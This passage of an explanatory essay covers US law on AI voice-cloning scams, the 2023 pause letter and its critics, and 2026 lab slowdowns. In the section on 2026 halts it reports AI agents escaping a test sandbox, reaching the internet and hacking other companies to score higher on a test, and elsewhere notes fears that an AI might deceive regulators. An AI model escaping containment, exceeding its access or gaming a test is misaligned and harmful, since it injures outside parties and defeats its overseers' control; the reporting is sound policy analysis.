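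Ruth's call probably counts as using an artificial voice, since the voice she heard belonged to nobody on the line. But some call centres use software that softens their workers' accents, and a broad reading of the term could require consent for those calls as well.

A judge hearing Ruth's case would now have more freedom to disagree with the FCC. In June 2025, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that federal district courts must interpret the Act for themselves in civil enforcement cases. They owe the agency's view "appropriate respect", according to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*, but need not follow it. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos?* (2025) lists seven federal circuits that had previously treated FCC interpretations as binding, including the Sixth Circuit,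 which covers Ruth's home state of Ohio.

The decision makes little difference to recorded voice clones, which the Act's text plainly covers. The coverage of live voice converters is more open to challenge, because the argument for it relies heavily on the FCC's ruling.

The summer 2024 proposal would also have required callers to disclose at the start of each call that they were using an AI-generated voice. AARP and Consumer Reports supported it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Political Consultants Fight FCC Move to Restrict AI Robocalls*. EPIC and other groups wanted callers to get explicit consent before using a clone of a specific person's voice. The FCC does not appear to have adopted the disclosure rule. A May 2026 Congressional Research Service review of the agency's work describes the February 2024 ruling but no disclosure requirement.

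### The fake Biden calls in New Hampshire

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in a voice that sounded like President Biden's. It told them to "save" their votes for the general election in November. Steve Kramer, a Democratic consultant who had done work for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, had commissioned the recording from a magician for $150. Phillips's campaign said it had known nothing about the recording.

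The FCC fined Kramer $6 million that September under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which forbids displaying a false number with intent to defraud or cause harm. The calls had violated the act by appearing to come from a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. The fine therefore didn't depend on the FCC's ruling about AI voices, which it adopted after the calls.

Lingo Telecom, a company that carried the fake Biden calls, agreed in August 2024 to pay $1 million. Phone companies use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to attach a digital signature to each call, with a rating of how sure they are that the caller may use the number shown. Lingo had given the fake calls the highest rating. The settlement required Lingo to check its customers' information more thoroughly.

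New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all 22 charges, 11 for voter suppression and 11 for impersonating a candidate. His lawyers had argued that the primary was not a real election, because the national party had not sanctioned it, and that Biden was not a candidate, because his name was not on the ballot. Kramer said after the trial that he would not pay the FCC's fine.

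The jury gave no reasons, so its verdict is weak evidence of whether the criminal law can deal with cloned voices. The two sides would have disputed much the same points if Kramer had hired an impressionist. In 2020 Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman ran a similar scheme without cloning, sending voters in majority-Black areas recorded calls that falsely warned that voting by mail could lead to arrest and debt collection. The FCC had already fined them about $5.1 million under the TCPA for calling mobile phones without consent.

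Lingo was easier to reach than most scammers, and the FCC has since put more pressure on phone companies. In August 2025 it effectively cut off about 1,400 providers by removing them from a database of companies whose calls other networks may carry. It already requires providers to know their customers, and in April 2026 it proposed specifying what information they must collect. Technology companies had resisted a similar duty when the FTC tried to extend its impersonation rule to suppliers.

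Better checks on phone companies could help with a call like Ruth's if the scammer used a false number. But according to the Congressional Research Service, only about 45% of calls have a full signature. STIR/SHAKEN also examines only a call's routing data, so it can't detect a cloned voice. A scammer who opens an account under a stolen identity and calls from his own number may pass.

### The 2026 petition on political calls

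On 31 August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC to let anyone making noncommercial political calls use artificial or prerecorded voices in calls to mobile phones without consent. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) confirms that the request includes AI-generated voices.

The group proposed conditions that already apply to noncommercial recorded calls to landlines. Each caller could make no more than three calls to a number in 30 days and would have to offer an automated opt-out (The Dispute Index, *Political AI robocalls without consent*, 2026). The Club for Growth said that AI would help campaigns reach voters in more languages. Its president, David McIntosh, told the Associated Press that a conversation with a voter deserved at least as much protection as a delivery update (carried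 by ABC News as *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, 2026).

McIntosh was referring to the FCC's existing exemption for calls about package deliveries. The comparison is weak, because people who order a package usually want to know when it will arrive. The comparison with landlines is stronger, because a recorded political message is no more deceptive on a mobile phone than on a landline, and many homes no longer have a landline.

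In *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, published by the National Consumer Law Center, Rouzer (2026) objected that the limit of three calls would apply separately to each campaign, committee and non-profit. If 20 of them used their full allowance, a voter could receive 60 calls in a month. Callers would also have ten days to honour a request to stop, which is a long time just before an election.

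Other laws would still forbid deceiving or intimidating voters. But the consent requirement is easier to enforce than most of those laws, because nobody has to prove what the caller intended. The proposed exemption would have made it harder for the FCC to fine Wohl and Burkman, and a future imitator of Kramer who showed his real number might escape the caller ID law too.

The FCC accepted replies until 19 October, 15 days before the midterm elections. The petition was still pending on 20 October, according to The Dispute Index, and the FCC does not appear to have ruled on it since. Even if the FCC grants the petition, a call like Ruth's will remain illegal, since a fraudulent demand for bail money is not a political message.

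### Victims' families in the Senate

On 16 November 2023, the Senate Special Committee on Aging heard about calls much like Ruth's. Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer, testified that he had answered the phone to what sounded like his son, Brett, crying. The caller said he had broken his nose in a car crash, had injured a pregnant woman and was in jail. A supposed public defender then told Schildhorn to send $9,000 for bail, the same sum Ruth loses in the invented case. Schildhorn phoned his daughter-in-law, and Brett soon appeared on a video call, unhurt.

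Schildhorn lost no money, but he complained that neither the courts nor law enforcement had offered him a remedy. Jennifer DeStefano, the Arizona mother whose daughter had seemed to be held by "bad men", had made a similar complaint to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that June. She said the police treated the call as a prank. The callers had demanded $1 million and then $50,000.

Neither family could show that the voice was a clone, but their evidence about the official response is stronger because they experienced it directly. Schildhorn's caller had probably committed wire fraud even though he got no money, but the families had no one with the time and means to investigate.

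Senator Bob Casey, the committee's chairman, and three colleagues also asked the FTC how it was tracking the use of AI in scams. The agency had no figures for cloned-voice fraud. Most of the bills then before Congress would have changed the duties or penalties for people who make synthetic media, and few dealt with the shortage of investigators.

### The federal bills

The main bills from 2023, and one from the following January, had different aims, and none of them passed in that Congress.

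| Bill | Main requirement | Could it have helped in Ruth's case? |
|---|---|---|
| REAL Political Ads Act, May 2023 | A disclaimer on political advertisements that use AI-generated images or video | No |
| DEEPFAKES Accountability Act, September 2023 | Labels on deepfakes, with prison terms for some people who leave them out | It would have added a charge against the caller |
| Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act, September 2023 | A task force led by the Treasury to study AI in finance and report to Congress | Only if the study led banks or Congress to act |
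| NO FAKES Act, draft of October 2023 | A national right for people to control digital copies of their voice and likeness | It would have given Daniel a claim |
| QUIET Act, January 2024 | Disclosure of AI on robocalls, and double the maximum penalties for some AI impersonation | It could have increased the caller's penalties |

Roll Call's *Group pushing FEC on deepfake ads submitting new petition* (2023) reported that Senator Amy Klobuchar and Representative Yvette Clarke sponsored the political advertising bill. Clarke also sponsored the DEEPFAKES Accountability Act. China already had a labelling law for synthetic media. An identifiable political campaign has reason to obey such a law, but a scammer impersonating someone will not disclose that the voice is fake.

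The study bill was the least ambitious, but it suited a problem the government could not yet measure. Its task force was to include banking regulators, who could have examined how often scammers used cloned voices to get past banks' security checks. The sponsors reintroduced it in 2025.

The NO FAKES Act drew the most attention because musicians and actors wanted it. Its sponsors introduced a formal version in July 2024 and another in April 2025. The 2025 version would also make companies liable for products designed mainly to copy particular people without permission. That might cover a service that advertised clones of named singers, but a general voice-cloning company could argue that its customers mostly copy their own voices or have permission. The bill would let Daniel sue over the copying of his voice, but it would give Ruth, who lost the money, no new claim.

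Sponsors reintroduced the QUIET Act in 2025. It would require callers to disclose when a robocall uses AI to imitate a human, and it would double the maximum fines for using AI to impersonate someone with intent to defraud. The government rarely collects such fines, so doubling them would do little by itself. A related bill, H.R. 334, would require AI-generated calls to include the number or address of whoever was responsible and to release the line within five seconds of the recipient hanging up.

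The Foreign Robocall Elimination Act has a better chance of changing behaviour because it applies to phone companies. The Senate version would require them to post a $100,000 bond before carrying calls in the United States, and the House version would let the FCC require a bond of up to that amount. Insurers backing the bonds would have a reason to examine how a phone company screens its customers. The cost would fall hardest on small providers, including honest ones.

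In November 2025 Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn introduced the AI Fraud Deterrence Act, which would raise penalties for several kinds of fraud when the offender uses AI. Longer sentences, like the QUIET Act's higher fines, would do little to deter a scammer who does not expect to be caught.

Klobuchar and Senator Shelley Moore Capito introduced the AI Scam Prevention Act the following month. It would forbid using AI to impersonate any person with intent to defraud, and would write the FTC's impersonation rule into statute. This comes closest to filling the gap left when the FTC did not extend its rule to individuals. But because the new ban would apply only to AI, investigators would have to show that the voice was synthetic. The FTC's own proposal would have covered impersonation by human mimics as well as by voice clones.

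None of these successors appears to have become law. The Congressional Research Service noted that, as of May 2026, the current Congress had held no hearings specifically on robocalls. That Congress had passed one major law on deepfakes, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This works because a known company hosts the image, but it would not help Ruth, whose call is over before she knows it was fake.

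### Two state laws

States moved faster. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects everyone's voice, not just famous singers' voices, against unauthorised use. It also allows suits against anyone who supplies software whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a person's voice or likeness without permission. This brings the argument over supplier liability into state law, with a test based on the product's main use. FraudGPT's makers would struggle to pass that test if they sold voice clones, but a service with many audiobook producers among its customers would probably pass.

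Pennsylvania passed a criminal law aimed more directly at scams. Since September 2025, the state has banned creating or distributing a realistic digital imitation of someone with intent to defraud or injure, knowing that it is a forgery. If the offender means to defraud someone or steal from them, the offence is a felony punishable by up to seven years in prison. If Ruth had lived in Pennsylvania and received her call after that date, local prosecutors who found the caller could have charged him without relying on the federal government.

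## The open letter for a six-month pause

In an open letter dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute sought to stop companies from training more powerful models. The anti-scam bills would have punished people who misused AI or made them label its output, but none would have stopped such training.

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, a winner of computing's Turing Award, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and others. Both men signed, as did Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, according to the institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). A few early signatures were fake. Someone had shared the letter online before its planned release, and people maliciously added names, according to the institute's *FAQs about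 FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

### What the signatories asked for

| Question | Request | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Who should stop? | All AI labs, including "all key actors" | Which companies and countries were key |
| What should they stop? | Training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | How to measure power |
| For how long? | At least six months | What would end the pause |
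| How would anyone check? | The pause should be "public and verifiable" | Who would inspect the labs, and what they would look for |
| What if the labs refused? | Governments should impose a moratorium | Which governments, and under what law |

Companies could keep selling and improving the models they already had. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

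"Beyond a reasonable doubt" is the standard of proof in a criminal trial, and it is very demanding for a new technology. A footnote claims ample legal precedent and cites the OECD's AI principles, but they require only that systems not pose an "unreasonable safety risk", which is a much weaker test. Most governments consider the risk from cars reasonable, though nobody could prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a new model will never kill anyone.

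The letter's vaguest term was "more powerful than GPT-4". Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100*, pointed out that the letter defined neither power nor a method of verification. The institute replied in its FAQs that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply above some threshold, but it didn't name one. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute, and the institute relied on an outside estimate. Another lab could not have been sure whether its next model exceeded GPT-4's compute unless OpenAI told it the figure.

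The letter had no legal force. US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back products, so the labs would have needed legal advice before agreeing to even a voluntary pause. A US moratorium would probably have required a new law. The FTC would have struggled to use Section 5 against a model that nobody outside the company could use yet.

### Seven recommendations to governments

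On 12 April 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Policymaking in the Pause*, a policy brief for governments. Its seven recommendations were meant to apply whether or not the labs paused.

| Subject | What the institute wanted | Possible effect on AI-enabled fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing | Independent auditors certify general-purpose and other high-risk systems before release | Auditors could test how readily a chatbot writes scam messages |
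| Computing power | Developers complete a risk assessment before they get access to large amounts of it | Very little, since voice cloning needs far less |
| National AI agencies | Agencies demand impact assessments and keep records of AI incidents | Incident records might improve the poor statistics on cloned-voice fraud |
| Liability | Some developers pay for harm without proof of fault | Victims might recover money from a company they can find |
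| Leaked models | Developers put a hidden mark in each model so that they can trace stolen copies | It could identify who leaked a model, but not who used it for fraud |
| Safety research | Governments spend much more, including at least a quarter of the resources of any national AI lab | Indirect at most |
| AI-generated content | Provenance standards, disclosure by chatbots, and duties to put users first | The only recommendation aimed mainly at deception |

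The first recommendation would have changed American practice most. The EU's draft AI Act already required assessments of high-risk systems before release, but the US government had only a voluntary framework. As the institute complained, a company following that framework could simply accept a risk it created for other people.

The institute wanted strict liability, meaning responsibility for harm without proof of fault, for developers of general-purpose systems and of systems likely to serve critical functions. If a developer had explicitly or implicitly authorised another company to deploy its system, a victim could recover the whole loss from either of them.

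The institute's reasoning fits negligence better than strict liability. It wanted developers to pay for "failing to exercise necessary diligence", which is roughly what negligence law already provides. Strict liability makes careful developers pay as well. The better argument for it is that developers know most about their own systems, so making them pay for every harm gives them a reason to look for precautions that a court would never think to demand.

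If Ohio had adopted the institute's rule before Ruth's call, she would have to argue that the voice-cloning service served a critical function, because a service that does one job isn't a general-purpose system. The institute defined critical functions as those that could materially affect people's wellbeing or rights, which is broad enough to give her a chance. If that argument succeeded, she would no longer have to prove that the company should have checked for Daniel's consent, but she would still have to find out which service the caller had used.

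Two other obstacles would remain. American product liability law usually excludes purely financial losses like Ruth's $9,000, and courts are often reluctant to hold a manufacturer responsible for a stranger's deliberate crime. The brief doesn't address either of these obstacles, or Section 230. Later, in October, the institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, asked senators to make clear that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content, even when somebody else wrote the prompt (*Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark*, 2023). This would have removed the cloning company's most obvious defence against a claim by Ruth.

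The rule would also have been very costly for honest developers. Technology companies later fought the FTC's "reason to know" standard for suppliers, and strict liability would apply regardless of what they knew. A chatbot company might have to pay for any scam email a customer wrote with its product, however hard it had tried to prevent that.

The brief mentions AI voice scams once, noting that criminals had already used the technology for financial fraud and citing the *Washington Post* article of that March in a footnote. The institute used the example to support more research on provenance, meaning records or signals that show where content came from and whether AI made it. It wanted a reasonable person to be able to tell whether content published online was synthetic. Such standards could help someone looking at a fake celebrity advertisement, but Ruth heard a voice over the phone and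 had no file to inspect.

The institute also wanted every government to adopt a "bot-or-not" law, which requires disclosure when a person is dealing with a chatbot. California had had one since 2019. Like the labelling bills in Congress, such laws might work on a company with an automated customer-service line, but not on a scammer. If Ruth's caller spoke live through a voice converter, he would have had nothing to disclose, because she was talking to a human.

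A less noticed part of this recommendation concerns loyalty to users. The institute worried that a developer might design a chatbot to favour products that earned the developer a commission, without telling the user. It wanted companies to disclose such conflicts of interest, and it wanted AI used for financial or legal advice to meet the duties that human advisers owe their clients. These rules might prevent some bad investment advice, but not advice from a fake trading platform whose owners intend to steal the money.

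### The case for a pause

The main argument for a pause was about competition. A lab might prefer to move more slowly, but if it slows down alone, its rivals overtake it. The institute thought that the labs would like a pause, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure to race. The signatories insisted on verification because a lab that suspects the others of cheating has the same reason to race as before.

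The signatories also cited OpenAI's statement that developers might at some point need to get independent review before training new systems and to limit the growth of computing power. They responded, "That point is now."

Another argument was that governments work slowly. The institute admitted that governments could not carry out all seven recommendations in six months, but thought a pause would "hold the moving target still" while they started. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, later made a similar complaint about speed in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

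Tegmark told the senators that existing systems could already deliver nearly all the benefits people expected from AI. That claim now looks too confident. By Amodei's account, models went within four years from barely writing a sensible line of code to writing most of the software at the big AI companies, with similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics. A six-month pause would have delayed those gains only a little, but Tegmark's argument would also support a much longer one.

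As evidence of danger, the institute cited a 2022 survey of more than 700 AI experts. Nearly half gave at least a 10% chance that AI's long-run effect would be extremely bad, on the scale of human extinction. That level of worry is striking, but it is little evidence of whether a six-month pause would help. The institute also mentioned researchers who had used a drug-discovery model to design new biochemical weapons, but a limit based on GPT-4 would not have covered such a specialised model.

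The institute's favourite precedent was recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Scientists halted some experiments over safety fears, agreed on rules at a 1975 meeting in Asilomar, California, and then resumed. This is a good example of a temporary pause, but most of the biologists worked in universities and had no product on sale, whereas OpenAI had paying customers and billions of dollars from Microsoft.

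### Enforcement, rivals and unused hardware

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, called the moratorium "a terrible idea". He said that only governments could enforce it, and that having them halt technologies they did not understand would be bad for competition and innovation.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubted that even governments could enforce a pause. They argued in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* that language models are far cheaper to build than nuclear weapons and that the know-how is widespread. A 4-gigabyte model based on Meta's LLaMA could already run on a 2020 laptop. This shows that nobody could contain small models, but the signatories had not proposed containing them. Training a model larger than GPT-4 took thousands of specialised chips and several months, and governments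 have a better chance of finding those chips.

Diomidis Spinellis, a software engineering professor, argues in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that the pause would be unfair because a limit set at GPT-4 would stop mainly OpenAI while other companies, including some whose staff had signed the letter, caught up. Musk, for example, registered a new AI company, xAI, the month the letter came out and announced it in July.

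The institute answered that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. That may have been right in 2023, when OpenAI seemed to have a clear lead, but the argument depends on the size of the lead. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart. If one of them now stopped alone for six months, it could easily fall behind. A pause that included every important lab would avoid this problem, which is why China's participation mattered so much.

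A subtler objection is "compute overhang". Chips keep improving during a pause even if nobody trains larger models on them, so when the pause ends, developers can jump straight to much more powerful systems. They would skip the intermediate models in which they would have discovered problems. This effect is small for a six-month pause. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows by about 19% in six months. Over ten years it would grow 32-fold, so the objection is much stronger against the long pauses that some critics of the letter preferred.

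The pause might also have changed nothing. Labs usually need months of preparation before they train their next large model, and Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. Outsiders could not verify this, but if it was true, OpenAI may have been doing roughly what the signatories wanted for a while without having agreed to it.

### Did the pause distract from fraud?

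The letter's first footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Its four authors were displeased, and one of them, Margaret Mitchell, said ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

Gebru, Bender and two colleagues (2023) replied to the letter on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds exaggerated what AI could do and drew attention away from the companies responsible for it. The existing harms they named were the exploitation of workers and their data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted companies to disclose synthetic media, document their training data and answer for what their products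 generate.

They also wrote that the letter addressed none of these harms. That is an overstatement, since their statement praises the letter's call for provenance and watermarking, and the signatories also asked for liability. The institute said it was also concerned about present harms and had supported the FTC's action on misleading claims about AI.

Still, the critics were right about the pause itself. It would not have affected the cloning service that Ruth's caller used or the chatbots already writing scam messages. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a pause on new AI does nothing about the harms of systems already in use. They thought it would be better to rely on product safety and consumer protection, with different rules for different uses. For voice cloning, that could mean deciding what a company must check before it copies someone's voice.

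One of their arguments applies less well to fraud. They doubted that AI would cause a flood of propaganda, because getting people to see false material is harder than producing it. But a scammer needs only one victim to answer the phone, so easier production helps him directly.

It is difficult to establish whether the letter diverted attention from fraud. After the letter, the FTC ran its Voice Cloning Challenge and finished its impersonation rule, and the FCC ruled on AI voices in early 2024. Congress passed neither a law on AI scams nor a pause. Consumer protection mostly deals with harm after it has happened, so it doesn't address the concerns of people who fear a disaster that nobody would survive.

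### Yudkowsky's case for a shutdown

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had written about the dangers of advanced AI for two decades, but he did not sign the letter. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) said that a six-month pause would be better than nothing but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

Yudkowsky was worried about what happens once AI becomes smarter than people. Engineers normally learn from failure, for example by studying a bridge that fell down and building a better one. In his TIME essay, he argued that a failure with superhuman AI would leave nobody alive to try again, so the first attempt must succeed. He saw no plan for achieving that, and thought research on controlling AI was far behind research on making it more capable.

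If Eliezer Yudkowsky is right, a six-month pause would achieve almost nothing, because the problem of making AI safe would be nearly as far from a solution when training resumed. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. He wrote that countries should be willing to enforce it by destroying a rogue data centre by airstrike, and he imagined nuclear powers accepting some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent such runs.

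Few governments would accept that risk without being almost certain that the alternative was extinction, and most AI researchers were nowhere near certain. But his essay does expose a weakness in the letter, whose signatories wrote of losing "control of our civilization" but proposed a pause of only six months.

### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as "a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others, according to Goudarzi (2023). Amodei also signed.

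None of the three company heads had signed the pause letter. They could sign this one because it did not ask them to stop doing anything. A reader could take it as support for a moratorium, for more research funding or for government contracts.

The Future of Life Institute supported the statement and tried to add the demands missing from it. *FLI on "A Statement on AI Risk" and Next Steps* (2023), published the same day, proposed treaties modelled on those for nuclear and biological weapons, an international inspection body, and licences for the most powerful systems. It said there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown" in the two months since the letter, and repeated the institute's call for a pause.

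No lab announced a pause during the rest of 2023, and the letter seems to have been much more effective at attracting publicity than at getting the pause it requested. When the six months were up, the Future of Life Institute pointed to hearings in Congress, meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the EU's AI Act. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, complained in the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that there had been a lot of talk and no new laws. That was true of the United States, though China's interim measures on generative AI had taken effect in August.

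### The September 2023 debate

That September, Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism invited researchers and campaigners to debate a pause online. Nearly all of them thought AI might be catastrophic, and some had signed the letter. But the organisers could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause, according to *Pause For Thought*, a summary on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. People had signed the letter as a compromise, though they wanted something else.

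Some wanted to pause later. They argued that safety researchers learn more from advanced models than from weak ones, so the best time to stop would be just before AI becomes dangerous, for as long as the leading lab stays ahead. But it is hard to know when that moment has come. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the same period, suggests that developers test their models for dangerous abilities and stop when they find them. In a survey of 51 experts that it cites, 93% agreed that labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This agreement doesn't settle what counts as "sufficiently" dangerous, so that would still have to be argued when a company has an expensive model ready to sell.

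David Manheim, a policy researcher, wanted governments to build a regulator first and stop only the models it could not clear. He conceded that nobody could yet monitor or enforce an immediate pause. Rob Bensinger, of Yudkowsky's institute, preferred a total stop, because a sufficiently capable AI might deceive the regulator too.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, opposed all calls for a pause. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023) argued that a worldwide pause was unlikely to happen and would be harmful if it did, because the enforcement it required would be so powerful that it might lead to permanent tyranny. Belrose also argued that a pause in only some countries would send the least cautious researchers to other countries and encourage companies to design models that stayed just within the legal limits.

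In the comments on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose roughly estimated a 30–40% chance of tyranny if efforts to enforce a global pause succeeded. Belrose put the chance of an existential catastrophe from failure to align AI, or make it pursue the goals its developers intended, at only 1–2%. On those figures, a pause would create a much larger risk than it removed, even if it eliminated the AI risk completely. Someone who put the AI risk at 50% could accept Belrose's estimate of tyranny and still want the pause.

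Manheim thought the tyranny estimate was far too high. He pointed out that countries had limited the spread of nuclear weapons and banned ozone-destroying chemicals without a world government. Another commenter replied that the great powers had built thousands of nuclear weapons before they agreed to any limits, and that several national leaders now described AI as essential. Manheim said afterwards that this had persuaded him a moratorium would be harder than he had thought. He also concluded that the two sides mostly shared values but disagreed about what would happen.

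### From a pause to a ban on superintelligence

The next large public appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence, had no six-month limit. Released on 22 October 2025, it called for a prohibition on developing AI that surpasses human intelligence. *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (The Nation, Thailand, 2025) reports that more than 800 people had signed the statement when it came out. They included five Nobel laureates and public figures from the political left and right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

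The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely, and "strong public buy-in". These conditions answer one question from 2023, when a pause should end, without setting a time limit. But they make it harder to tell which training runs are banned. A regulator can at least count the operations in a run, but nobody can say in advance which run will produce a system smarter than people, and a company could deny that it was trying to build one.

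By the summer of 2026, people inside the leading labs were openly discussing a slowdown. They worried particularly that AI would soon do most AI research, so that each model would help build a stronger one faster than people could check the results. On 4 June, Anthropic published a post on the subject by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) presents it as a call for a pause, but Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026) quotes more careful wording. Anthropic thought it would be good for the world "to have the option" to slow down or pause.

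An open letter by AI company employees, "Pacing the Frontier", made a similar request on 28 July. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. According to Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the signatories wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. Employees of the competing companies were now making the same argument about competition as in 2023.

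Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as something to use if a slowdown became necessary. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories disagreed among themselves. The modest wording probably helped them all to sign, as it had with the extinction statement in May 2023. Unlike that statement, this letter gave the government a specific task, which the signatories of the 2023 pause letter had skipped when they asked for a "verifiable" pause without saying how to verify it.

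In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the main sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called on AI labs to agree on a joint pacing framework immediately, without waiting for the federal government.

### The halts of 2026

By then, OpenAI had stopped some of its own work. On 21 July it revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 18 August the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026).

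OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company described its new precautions in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. The delay did not follow an accident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling it "very substantial" in such a close race.

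The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its rivals have not stopped.

These halts show that a company can interrupt frontier training without collapsing, which was not obvious in 2023. But they were very different from the pause the letter proposed. Each company decided alone what to stop and when to restart, and the public had to rely on its account. The longest halt lasted about a quarter of the six months the signatories had asked for.

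### Amodei's plan and the Sanders–Casar bill

Amodei announced the delay in an essay that also set out proposals for Congress. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes it as a sequel to one in September, when Amodei had called for a slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five principles:

1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
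2. Outsiders must test and audit them.
3. Evaluators must work inside the labs, with access like that of employees.
4. A speed limit must prevent AI from taking over its own improvement completely.
5. The government must be able to pace the frontier.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The government could also block risky training. The paper's first two principles resemble the Future of Life Institute's April 2023 recommendation on auditing. The waiting period is new, and it is easier to define than a pause on models "more powerful than GPT-4" because an evaluator inside the company could see which model was doing the research.

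Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland disagrees. He argues that making AI safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so the two countries will need a deal. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious. If China kept racing anyway, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing. That plan depends on being able to restart quickly, and on China treating the pause as an offer to negotiate, when it could also see a chance to catch up.

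David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Narayanan had made a similar complaint about the 2023 letter, suspecting it would benefit the companies it was supposed to regulate. The suspicion is more natural when the head of a leading lab proposes the rules. Large companies can afford auditors and resident evaluators more easily than small ones. However, the proposed wait would most hold back the company with the strongest model, which might well be Anthropic.

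The most far-reaching proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development, create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and ban systems with certain "precursor" traits. Unlike the 2025 statement, the list of traits would give prosecutors something to look for before superintelligence exists. But existing products may already have some of these traits, an objection that Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) makes in its title.

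The bill has not become law. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Amodei's speed limit is aimed at the same danger, but he would let companies continue after a wait.

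## The complaint against GPT-4 and Italy's block on ChatGPT

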